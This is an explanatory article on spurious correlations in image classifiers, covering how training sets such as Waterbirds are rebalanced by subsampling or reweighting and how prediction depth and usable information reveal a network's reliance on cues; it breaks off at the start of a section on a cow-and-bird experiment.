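# Rebalancing training data to remove spurious correlations, and what it changes inside a network

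## Spurious correlations, groups and how a training set is balanced

A spurious correlation is a link between some property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, and many photographs of birds show water. A neural network trained on such photographs to tell cows from birds can score well by recognising grass and water, but it will then misclassify a cow standing in the surf. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed this effect in a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture of a cow, the closest label it gave was "mammal".

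Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word shortcut for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under changed conditions. One of their examples is a network that labels a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list other research communities' names for the problem, including simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up unrelated signals). They complain that each community mostly cites its own work.

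In the cow and bird task the background is the cue, or spurious attribute: a property of the input that goes with the label in training but not in the test or in use. The shape of the animal is a core feature, which predicts the label in training and in the test alike. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, put the difference into a pair of formulas. Write x for the image, y for the label and s for the cue. Then

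P_train(x, y, s) = P(x | s, y) · P_train(s | y) · P(y)

P_test(x, y, s) = P(x | s, y) · P_test(s) · P(y)

The first and last factors are the same in both lines. A cow on grass looks the same in training and test, and cows are equally common in both. Only the middle factor changes, because the background depends on the animal in training but not in the test.

### Groups and standard training

A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the cue, so two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. In Murali and colleagues' experiment, the usual pairing holds for 90% of the training images. In a set of 1,000 images with as many cows as birds, that would mean 450 cows on grass, 450 birds on water, 50 cows on water and 50 birds on grass. The two large groups, which follow the usual pairing, are called the majority groups, and the two small ones are called the minority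 groups. A training set in which the cue predicts the label, as it does here, is called correlated, or skewed in some papers.

Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network until the average loss over the training set is as small as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output for an example departs from the correct label. If n is the number of training examples, n_g the number in group g, and L_g the average loss within that group, then

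average loss = sum over groups of (n_g / n) · L_g

so every group counts in proportion to its size. In the example the two minority groups together contribute a tenth of the total. A network that recognises backgrounds and nothing else already gets nine images in ten right, and little of what remains in the average pushes it to look at the animal.

Even if training continues until the model classifies every image correctly, the remaining tenth need not push it towards the core feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this with artificial data in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and a cue of +1 or −1, and the two agree in 90% of cases. The input consists of 100 core numbers scattered around the label with a variance of 100, followed by 100 numbers scattered around the cue with a variance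 of 1, so the cue is much easier to read. A large model that follows the cue gets one example in ten wrong unless it memorises those examples, which it can do by fitting their noise. A model that follows the core numbers would misread many examples in all four groups and would have to memorise those instead. The researchers hypothesise that training favours the solution that requires less memorisation. They acknowledge that their model prefers the cue because it is less noisy, and that a model might prefer a real cue for another reason, such as the core feature requiring a more complex computation.

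Average accuracy hides poor performance on individual groups, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it the main measure for this kind of problem. The network that uses only backgrounds has a worst-group accuracy of 0% because it misclassifies every cow on water and every bird on grass.

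### Three test sets

The same model gets very different scores depending on how the test set relates to the training set. The table below gives two models' scores on 1,000 test images, 500 of each animal. One model uses only the cue. The other is hypothetical but more realistic, and correctly classifies 99% of majority-group images and 60% of minority-group images.

| Test set | Cow on grass | Bird on water | Cow on water | Bird on grass | Cue-only model | 99% / 60% model |
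|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed like the training set | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 95.1% |
| Balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 79.5% |
| Flipped | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 | 10% | 63.9% |

The cue-only model is right on exactly those images whose background agrees with the usual pairing, which number 900 in the top row, 500 in the middle one and 100 in the bottom one. It scores 50% on the balanced set, as guessing would, but it does so by getting two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong. On the flipped set, where the pairing of cue and label is the reverse of that in training, it scores far below chance. Guessing could not produce that result, so a score well under 50% on a flipped set is good evidence that a model is using the cue, though a score above 50% is no evidence that it isn't, as the right-hand column shows. Apart from sampling noise, worst-group accuracy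 does not depend on how many images each group has, so it is the same in all three rows, at 0% for the cue-only model and 60% for the other.

The top row shows the usual practice in machine learning, which is to shuffle the data and set part of it aside for testing. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such a test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both do well on it. Delzer and Bender add that the validation set, which developers use to choose settings such as the learning rate, often carries the same correlation, so developers may also choose settings that favor the cue. The formulas above describe a balanced test set, in which the background is independent of the animal. Murali and colleagues went further in their cow and bird experiment and tested on flipped images.

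### Waterbirds

Much of the evidence on balancing comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper. It is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Sagawa and colleagues made the images by cutting birds out of photographs of 200 species and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds such as gulls and albatrosses, and waterfowl such as mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The water backgrounds show the ocean or a lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

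The training set has 4,795 images. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,498 images of landbirds on land, 184 of landbirds on water, 56 of waterbirds on land and 1,057 of waterbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of these, or 95%. Land backgrounds predict the type of bird more reliably than water backgrounds because landbirds are more than three times as common as waterbirds. A landbird appears in 98.4% of the images with a land background, while a waterbird appears in 85.2% of those with a water background.

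Several papers assign these numbers to the wrong birds. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats the error. According to the dataset's makers, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images. The error doesn't change the group sizes or the arithmetic of balancing, but it reverses which kind of bird is rare.

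The test set instead has 2,225 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each. It counts as balanced, even though the groups differ in size, because the background carries no information about the type of bird. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups with some precision. Had they kept the 95% pairing, only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would have been on land, and a single image would have changed that group's accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. When they report average accuracy on Waterbirds, they weight the four groups by their shares in the training set, so the average describes performance on data distributed like the training set, not on the balanced test set.

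### Recipes for balancing

A training set is balanced when the cue carries no information about the label. Experimenters who can choose their images freely can collect the same number for every group, as Murali and colleagues did for cows and birds. Those with a fixed dataset have to rebalance it, commonly by one of three procedures.

1. Subsampling. Count the images in each group and find the smallest group. Draw that many images at random from every group, discard all the others, and run standard training on what is left. The draw happens once, before training starts.
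2. Upsampling. Keep all the images. Each time the training procedure needs an image, pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and then pick an image at random from within it.
3. Upweighting. Keep all the images and draw them as usual, but multiply the loss of each image from group g by the weight w_g = n / (G · n_g), where G is the number of groups.

The weight in the third recipe follows from the formula for the average loss. Standard training multiplies each group's mean loss by n_g / n. Multiplying again by n / (G · n_g) cancels the group's size and leaves 1 / G, or a quarter for each of four groups, so the network minimises the plain mean of the group losses. Sagawa and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, use n / n_g, which makes every weight G times larger but does not change which network has the smallest loss.

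Upsampling and upweighting are both called reweighting. For upsampling, an image's weight is the average number of times it appears in n draws. The recipes give the following on Waterbirds.

| Group | Training images | Kept by subsampling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 56 | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 56 | 1.13 |

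Subsampling keeps 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images, or just under 5%. It discards nearly all the landbirds on land and 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, which were already scarce. Reweighting keeps every image but cannot add new waterbirds on land. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land comes up about 21 times in every 4,795 draws, while a given landbird on land comes up about once in three times as many draws. An image from the rarest group therefore counts more than 60 times as much as one from the most common group.

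LaBonte and colleagues note that upsampling and upweighting are equivalent in expectation. They also cite a proof that subsampling and upsampling the groups are equivalent given access to the full data distribution. This second equivalence may not hold when the set of images is finite and the network is large enough to memorise them. In their own experiments, which balanced classes, subsampling behaved quite differently from upsampling and upweighting. They suspect the cause is overfitting to images that are repeated many times during training.

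The names of these methods vary from paper to paper, so it is safer to check the procedure than to rely on the name. LaBonte and colleagues use "subsetting" for what Idrissi and colleagues call "subsampling" and others call "downsampling". Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for changing how often an image is drawn, which is upsampling.

### Balancing classes is not balancing groups

All these recipes can also be applied to classes instead of groups. The experimenter evens out the numbers of landbirds and waterbirds and ignores the backgrounds. This takes much less work because the class labels already exist, whereas balancing groups requires somebody to have recorded the cue for every training image. But balancing classes does not balance the backgrounds within each class, so the type of bird can still be correlated with the background.

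Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so class subsampling keeps all the waterbirds and a random 1,113 of the landbirds. On average, about 1,057 of the remaining landbirds are on land and 56 on water, while 1,057 of the waterbirds are on water and 56 on land. The classes are now equal in size, but the background still predicts the label correctly in 95% of the images. Subsampling also reduces the number of landbirds on water, already a minority group, from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues identified this as the reason class subsampling lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

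The effect of class subsampling depends on which class the small groups belong to. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the cue is gender. Its one very small group, 1,387 blond men, is in the smaller class, blond people. Class subsampling keeps all of these pictures and removes pictures of people who are not blond, so the share of blond men in the training set rises from 0.9% to nearly 3%. That helps, but hair colour and gender are still correlated, since about 94% of the blond people in the set are women, compared with roughly half of those who are not blond.

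### What could change inside the network

Test scores show whether a network has stopped following the cue, but finding out what balancing changed inside the network requires looking at its layers. A deep network is a chain of layers. The first layer takes the pixels of an image, computes a long list of numbers from them and passes the list to the next layer, which computes a new list from it, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each label. The list a layer passes on is its representation of the image. A representation may contain information about the colour of the ground, the outline of a beak, or both.

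A probe is a simple classifier fitted to a layer's representation to test what can be read from it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, take the list of numbers h from one layer and fit a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), which multiplies the numbers by weights W, adds constants b and turns the results into probabilities for the labels. They compare probes to thermometers because the fitting changes only W and b, not the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, their probes for the object category were wrong on 94% of the validation images after the first block of layers and on 31% after the last. The category becomes easier for a simple classifier to read with depth, even though later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier layers from which they are computed.

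A probe can predict features other than the label the network was trained on. Researchers can fit one probe for the background and another for the bird, then compare them layer by layer. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the network, but does not prove that the network's answer depends on it.

A network trained on balanced images may do better on the flipped test set than one trained on correlated images because it has learned features that the other lacks, such as the shape of a wing. It may also have much the same features but use them differently, with the last layer giving more weight to the bird and less to the forest behind it. This is a serious possibility, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks that rely on the cue often still represent the core feature well. The two networks may also reach their decisions at different depths. A network that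 relies on the colour of the ground could settle its answer in an early layer, while one that has to recognise an animal might need more layers. These explanations can be true together, but they call for different measurements. Probes for the core feature give evidence about what the network has learned, and refitting only the last layer gives evidence about how it uses what it has learned. Prediction depth measures where the decision is made, and is defined as the earliest layer from which nearest-neighbour probes at every later layer match the network's final answer.

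## Prediction depth and how it responds to an easy cue

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, proposed prediction depth as a measure of how hard an example is for a given network. They reasoned that a network reaches its final prediction for an easy image within a few layers and needs more layers for a hard one. If a cue makes a task easier, a network trained with the cue should reach its predictions in earlier layers than a network trained without it.

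### Computing prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues compute the depth of one image in a trained network as follows.

1. Run the training images through the network and store their representations at a series of layers. The series starts with the raw input and ends with the softmax probabilities.
2. Run the image of interest through the same network. At each of those layers, find the 30 training images whose representations lie closest to it.
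3. Let the 30 neighbours vote with their labels. The most common label is the probe's answer at that layer.
4. Find the earliest layer from which every probe, there and later, gives the same answer as the network itself. That layer is the prediction depth. If even the probe on the raw input agrees, along with all the others, the depth is 0.

The table below shows invented votes for three photographs in a six-layer network that tells cows from birds. Each number counts the cows among the 30 neighbours, so 16 or more is a majority for "cow".

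| Photograph | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Network's answer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 19 | 24 | 27 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Cow | 0 |
| Cow in snow | 11 | 17 | 13 | 20 | 26 | 29 | 30 | Cow | 3 |
| Cow on water | 16 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Bird | 1 |

The cow in snow has a majority for "cow" at layer 1, but the majority goes back to "bird" at layer 2, so its depth is 3. The cow on water has a depth of 1 even though the network gets it wrong. Depth is measured against the network's own answer, so a low depth shows only that the network settled on that answer in an early layer. Baldock and colleagues considered using the true label instead, but they would then have needed a separate rule for misclassified images.

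They chose nearest-neighbour probes over linear probes like those of Alain and Bengio because a linear probe would have put nearly every training image at the same shallow depth. They tried logistic regression, a linear classifier, on a standard image network (VGG16) trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR10). The classifier separated the training images into their classes perfectly after the first convolution. Nearest-neighbour probes become accurate only when images of one class lie close together, so prediction depth marks the layer at which the network has grouped an image with others of its predicted class. A linear probe may be able to identify the class well before that layer.

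The last probe and the network almost always agree, and an image on which they disagree gets no prediction depth. Most of the trained networks had no such images, and the rest had fewer than one in 10,000. Searching the whole training set for neighbours at every layer takes a lot of computation, which some later implementations reduce. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on a visualisation tool, uses an approximate neighbour search on compressed representations.

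### What depth tracks

Baldock and colleagues tested prediction depth with three architectures on four datasets. For each combination they trained 250 networks, holding out a random tenth of the images each time, so each image was left out of training for about 25 networks. In ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, mean depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), followed by SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which has a hundred categories. Most people would probably rank the tasks from easiest to hardest in the same order.

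The networks also agreed more on images with a lower average prediction depth. The researchers measured agreement on each held-out image as the share of networks that gave the most common answer. At low depths, nearly every network gave the same answer. At higher depths, the answer often depended on the random seed (which sets the starting weights) and on which images the network had trained on. The lowest agreement at each depth decreased roughly linearly as depth increased. Predictions at low depth were also more accurate on average, but when most networks were wrong about a low-depth image, they tended to make the same mistake.

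Images that settle in early layers are usually also the ones a network learns early in training. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR10 training images random labels. Early in training, the network assigned the mislabelled images to their original classes, and only later did it learn the false labels. In the finished network, the nearest-neighbour probes showed a similar progression from the first layer to the last. Images with lower depth also tended to have a larger gap between the network's two highest scores. On CIFAR10, the correlation between depth and the logarithm of this gap was −0.70.

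Prediction depth was stable across random seeds and fairly stable across architectures. Depths from ResNet18 and VGG16, both convolutional networks, matched more closely than depths from VGG16 and a plain fully connected network. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared several scores of example difficulty and found them noisy in individual training runs, though strongly correlated with a single notion of difficulty. An average over a dataset or over many runs is therefore safer evidence than the depth of one image in one network.

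Some of the low-depth mistakes seem to come from a cue. ResNet18 tended to mistake birds flying against a blue background for aeroplanes. When these images were not in the training set, their depth was low and the network's answer was nearly always wrong. When they were in the training set, their depth was high, because the network had trouble connecting them with other birds. A cue would produce this pattern, but Baldock and colleagues did not test whether the blue background was responsible.

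High depth can also accompany mistakes. The researchers selected the 100 images that came closest to having a high depth when held out and a low depth in training. The full network classified 25% of them correctly, while the nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 classified 98% correctly, so for most of these images the later layers had overturned a correct early answer. Because these were extreme cases, the gain is weak evidence about ordinary images. The researchers also warn against treating low depth as a goal, and would not expect a network to generalise well if its later layers were frozen.

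### Harmful and benign cues

Murali and colleagues used prediction depth to test for cues. They start from three premises: a cue hurts only if it is easier to learn than the core feature, early layers tend to learn easy features, and networks learn easy features early in training. A harmful cue should therefore produce a cluster of images with low prediction depth, possibly after the first few passes through the training data.

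Their procedure differs slightly from the original. They use 29 neighbours and report that any number from 5 to 30 gives similar results. Their formula compares each probe with the later probes instead of with the network's own answer. This makes almost no difference in a finished network, but they also wanted to measure networks during training, when many answers are still unsettled. For a task with two classes, they treat a vote as invalid if one class's share is between 0.4 and 0.6 (12 to 17 of the 29 votes). If any of the last three layers gives an invalid vote, the image's depth is undefined.

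They define a harmful cue with a measure of difficulty, Ψ, which can be the mean prediction depth. For a given model, the cue s is harmful if

Ψ(x, y) < Ψ(x, y | do(s))

where both sides refer to the training data. The notation do(s) stands for an intervention on the cue that breaks its link with the label. A cue is thus harmful if the task becomes harder for the model once the cue no longer predicts the label, and benign otherwise. Balancing a training set is one way to carry out such an intervention, so if depth is the measure of difficulty, balancing away a harmful cue should raise the mean depth.

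The definition covers some harmless cues. Suppose a network has to tell even digits from odd ones, and every picture of an even digit has a composite number in the corner while every picture of an odd digit has a prime. The corner number predicts the label perfectly, but recognising primes is much harder than recognising digits, so Murali and colleagues expect the network to ignore it.

Whether a cue is harmful also depends on the model. In another of their examples, even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have one in the bottom right. A fully connected network can learn the position of the patch, but a model that cuts the image into pieces and combines them without regard to position cannot, so it has to use the digit.

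Nothing in the definition mentions test accuracy. Whether cues that lower depth also damage accuracy is a matter for experiment.

### Adding a patch to characters

Murali and colleagues' simplest experiment used Kuzushiji-MNIST, small images of Japanese characters in ten classes. They made a copy of the dataset with a white patch in every image, at a different position for each class, and trained one VGG16 network on each version. The mean prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. On clean test images, the network trained with the patch was right about 8% of the time, compared with about 98% for the other network.

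Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the first network used almost nothing in the characters to produce its answers. The researchers also applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect an output, and in the first layer it highlighted mainly the patch. They repeated the depth measurements in four runs with different seeds, and the order of the datasets by mean depth stayed the same.

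The patch was the only difference between the two training sets, so it must have changed the accuracy. The depths are a little harder to interpret, because the researchers measured one network on images with patches and the other on images without them. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, separated the effect of training from the effect of the test images. As *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes it, they trained one network with an artificial cue and one without, then measured both on the same test images, where the cue appeared equally often in each class. They used a t-test to compare the mean depths. They found that a cue's visual complexity was correlated with the depth at which it appeared in the network and with how heavily the network relied on it.

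### Chest drains in X-rays

Murali and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring cue, the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The drain is visible on an X-ray, so a network learning to detect the condition can use it as a cue. But the patients who most need a diagnosis have not yet been treated, so they have no drain.

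The researchers made two versions of a public X-ray dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In one, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, and in the other none did. The healthy patients were the same in both. In DenseNet-121, a network with 121 layers, the mean prediction depth was 53.43 for the version with drains and 75.33 for the version without.

They then measured the AUC of a network trained on the NIH data. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It was 0.94 for sick patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without. This is weaker evidence than the patch experiment, because patients with drains may differ from untreated patients in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. The researchers also had to rely on another network to label the drains.

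After one pass through the training data, the prediction depths of the X-rays already clustered around layers 4, 40 and 88. The clusters at layers 4 and 40 hardly changed afterwards, while the one at layer 88 grew as images with undefined depth joined it. Grad-CAM showed the early layers responding to drains and irrelevant marks on the images. In two other X-ray datasets, where most of the sick and healthy patients came from different sources, the depths clustered in the first four layers. Accuracy alone did not reveal a problem during training, but Murali and colleagues conclude that an early cluster should raise suspicion, particularly when the task is hard for people.

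Some harmful cues, however, appear only after the first layers. Murali and colleagues trained a very small convolutional network to detect the drains themselves, and it reached an AUC of only 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. A drain is easier to recognise than a collapsed lung, but recognising it still takes several layers.

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) compared artificial cues in chest X-rays. They attached linear probes to a ResNet-18 and measured confidence, meaning how far each probe's output was from 0.5. Confidence was extremely high in the earliest layers when faint noise across the whole image marked the disease, but when the cue was a small square, most of the excess confidence appeared only in later layers.

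In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with real drains. They fitted probes to the 16 blocks of a frozen ResNet-50 trained on other X-ray data. The probes' confidence stayed low and level for patients with and without drains until block 13, where the two groups began to diverge. The final probe relied on drains much less than Murali and colleagues' network did, with an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. The drain labels were unreliable, though, and three of the five images the researchers inspected had an unlabelled drain. Both teams measured confidence with linear probes, so their layers do not correspond exactly to prediction depths. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy (2025) used yet another method and found that shortcut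 learning was spread throughout the network.

Prediction depths can also cluster in the early layers without any cue. In Baldock and colleagues' experiments, the nearest-neighbour probes matched the network's final prediction from the input onward for most Fashion MNIST images, because the task is easy. A low mean depth is much more informative when compared with that of a network trained on the same task without the cue. As *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* points out, that comparison requires a dataset free of the cue, which may not exist for a real medical problem.

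### Stacked images

Murali and colleagues tested whether a cue has to be easier than the core feature to do damage. They stacked pairs of small images, with the core feature below and the cue above. Each half came from one of two classes. For example, a picture might have a coat or a dress below and a 0 or a 1 above, with one digit always paired with coats and the other with dresses. They trained ResNet-18 networks on six such combinations, then blacked out the upper half of the test images to see how well the networks did with the lower half alone.

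The table gives the mean depth of each half when a network learns it separately, and the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over four runs.

| Upper half (cue) | Lower half (core feature) | Accuracy on lower half alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs, 6.8 | MNIST digits, 2.2 | 99.5% ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR10 photographs, 6.8 | Fashion MNIST clothing, 3.9 | 99.0% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR10 photographs, 6.8 | Japanese characters, 5.0 | 98.3% ± 1.1 |
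| MNIST digits, 2.2 | Japanese characters, 5.0 | 50.5% ± 2.6 |
| MNIST digits, 2.2 | Fashion MNIST clothing, 3.9 | 50.8% ± 3.0 |
| Japanese characters with a patch, 1.1 | MNIST digits, 2.2 | 68.8% ± 20.0 |

With both halves visible, the networks averaged at least 98.9% on every combination, so an ordinary test would not have revealed a problem in any of them. With the upper half blacked out, accuracy stayed above 98% where the cue was harder than the core feature, even though the photographs used as the cue predicted the label perfectly. Where digits were the cue for clothing or characters, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Whether the digits did harm depended on what they were paired with.

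In the last row, the patch and the digits are both very easy, with depths only 1.1 apart. Murali and colleagues report that the network relied on the patch with some random seeds and on the digits with others, which explains the large spread. They attribute this to the small gap in depth. However, a gap of 1.7 between digits and clothing was enough to make the networks rely on the cue consistently. If the size of the gap determines whether they do, the threshold is between 1.1 and 1.7, but six combinations with four runs each are too few to establish that.

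An accuracy of 50% shows that the network's answers do not usefully depend on the lower half once the upper half is gone. The network may still represent the lower half well, as Kirichenko and colleagues often found with the stacked images that these are modeled on.

### When balancing can help

These results suggest that balancing helps most when the cue is easier than the core feature. If the cue is harder, the network already ignores it, and subsampling would discard images for little or no benefit. If the two are about equally easy, a single training run may be misleading, because another seed could produce a network that relies on the other feature. In that case, balancing should make the outcome depend less on the seed, though the stacked-image experiment did not test this.

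Subsampling or reweighting could not have balanced the training data, because the cue matched the label in every image and the minority groups were therefore empty. The experimenters would have had to make new images with mismatched halves. Murali and colleagues tested balancing directly on photographs of cows and birds, and it moved the mean prediction depth towards later layers.

A network's reliance on a cue depends on both how easy the cue is to learn and how reliably it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2024) describes a trade-off between how predictive a feature is and how available it is to the network. In the paper's experiments, linear models showed relatively little bias towards available features, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce a bias.

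LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a result about both factors for a two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, so neither is useful alone. The third number is the cue, and it equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples. The network can use the cue directly, but it has to combine two numbers to obtain the core feature.

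The proof shows that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. If λ shrinks quickly enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups. This happens even with enough training data to learn the core feature if the cue were absent. Once the network classifies the majority examples with a wide margin, they contribute little to further learning, and the core feature remains suppressed.

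The researchers have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature as well if λ stays fixed, meaning that minority examples remain a constant share of the data. This gives some reason to expect balancing to work, since balancing raises that share to a half. But the network does not forget the cue. Qiu et al. (2023) also found in *Complexity Matters* that networks retain a cue after learning the core feature perfectly. Better accuracy after balancing therefore does not prove that the cue has disappeared from the representation.

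Early learning of the cue may help with balancing a dataset. Yang and Dziugaite (2023) proved in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that a network's outputs early in training can separate the examples that contain a cue. In principle, this could identify groups in a dataset where nobody has recorded the cue.

### Usable information and Proposition 1

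Murali and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the link between depth and cues, based on usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Usable information is the information that a limited class of predictors, V, can extract. An encrypted message contains almost none for an eavesdropper who cannot break the code. In classical information theory, encrypting a message does not change how much information it carries, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

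Let f[x](y) be the probability that a predictor f gives to label y after seeing input x. The remaining uncertainty H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log2 f[x](y) that any predictor in V can achieve. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see only a blank input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The corresponding quantity for a single example is its pointwise usable information,

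PVI(x → y) = log2 g'[x](y) − log2 g[∅](y)

where g' is the best predictor that sees the input and g the best one that sees a blank. Suppose two classes are equally common, so that g gives each a probability of 0.5. If g' gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the example has about 0.85 bits of usable information. If g' gives it only 0.3, the value is about −0.74, because the predictor would have done better without seeing the image.

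*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about the label in a form that a given class of predictors cannot use. The early layers of ResNet-50, where Alain and Bengio's probes did badly, are an example.

Murali and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty in their two experiments. For the Japanese characters, it was 0.0024 with the patch and 0.0585 without. For the X-rays, it was 0.1171 with drains and 0.2321 without. The label proportions were the same with and without the cue, so less remaining uncertainty means more usable information. In both experiments, the dataset with the lower mean prediction depth had more usable information.

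The paper's Proposition 1 is meant to explain this. Informally, the proposition is that a dataset with a cue has more usable information for a convolutional network than one without the cue if its mean prediction depth is sufficiently lower. The formal version applies to an N-layer network under four assumptions.

1. The network is well trained. From any layer onwards, the rest of the network is the best available predictor of the label from that layer's representation.
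2. There is a layer K after which the remaining layers can compute anything a nearest-neighbour probe can, and more.
3. From each layer to the next, the information usable by a nearest-neighbour probe grows by at least τ and at most ε.
4. The depths of the two datasets are well separated. With the cue, a share 1 − ψ of the examples have a depth of at most L, where L is no greater than K. Without the cue, a share 1 − ψ have a depth greater than K. The share of exceptions, ψ, is below one half, and L is also less than N − ψm, where m is the largest value of −log p(y) for any class.

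The result depends mainly on the fourth assumption, that most examples in one dataset settle before most examples in the other. This is much stronger than requiring the two means to differ. Murali and colleagues use this assumption to explain the erratic results with the patch and the digits, where the depths were too close together for the proposition to apply.

The proof compares a lower bound with an upper bound. Let δ be the pointwise usable information at which a nearest-neighbour vote counts as settled. With the cue, most examples have at least δ by layer L, and each of the next K − L layers adds at least τ. Without the cue, most examples have less than δ at layer K, the remaining N − K layers add at most ε each, and the exceptions contribute at most ψm. This gives

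usable information with the cue ≥ (1 − ψ)δ + (K − L)τ

usable information without the cue ≤ (1 − ψ)δ + (N − K)ε + ψm

The first quantity is guaranteed to exceed the second only if (K − L)τ is at least (N − K)ε + ψm, which the four assumptions do not ensure. Since τ cannot be larger than ε, the distance between L and K must be at least the number of layers after K, and usually greater.

The patch experiment does not meet that condition if ψ is 0.2, the value Murali and colleagues use in an example. If 80% of the clean characters had a depth greater than K, their mean depth would be at least 0.8 × (K + 1). The actual mean was 5.25, so K is at most 5. VGG16 has 16 layers, so at least 11 come after K and at most 5 are between L and K.

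The lower bound also assumes that no exception in the dataset with the cue has negative usable information, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that pointwise values can be negative, as in the example with a probability of 0.3. The proof also treats a settled vote as evidence about the true label, whereas depth concerns the network's own answer. This difference matters little for training images that the network classifies correctly, but it would matter for a cow on water that the network quickly takes for a bird. The measurements on characters and X-rays agree with the proposition, but the proof would need a further assumption to explain them.

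## Cows and birds: one task learned from correlated and from balanced images

Murali and colleagues trained one network on a correlated set of cow and bird photographs and another on a balanced set. Both sets contained the cue but differed in how well it predicted the label, whereas the white-patch and chest-drain experiments compared a dataset that had a cue with one that lacked it. The network trained on balanced images was much more accurate on a flipped test set, and its prediction depths were higher. The change in depth is harder to interpret than the gain in accuracy, because the researchers measured each network's depths with its own training images, so balancing the images changed the measurement as well as the network.

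### The experiment

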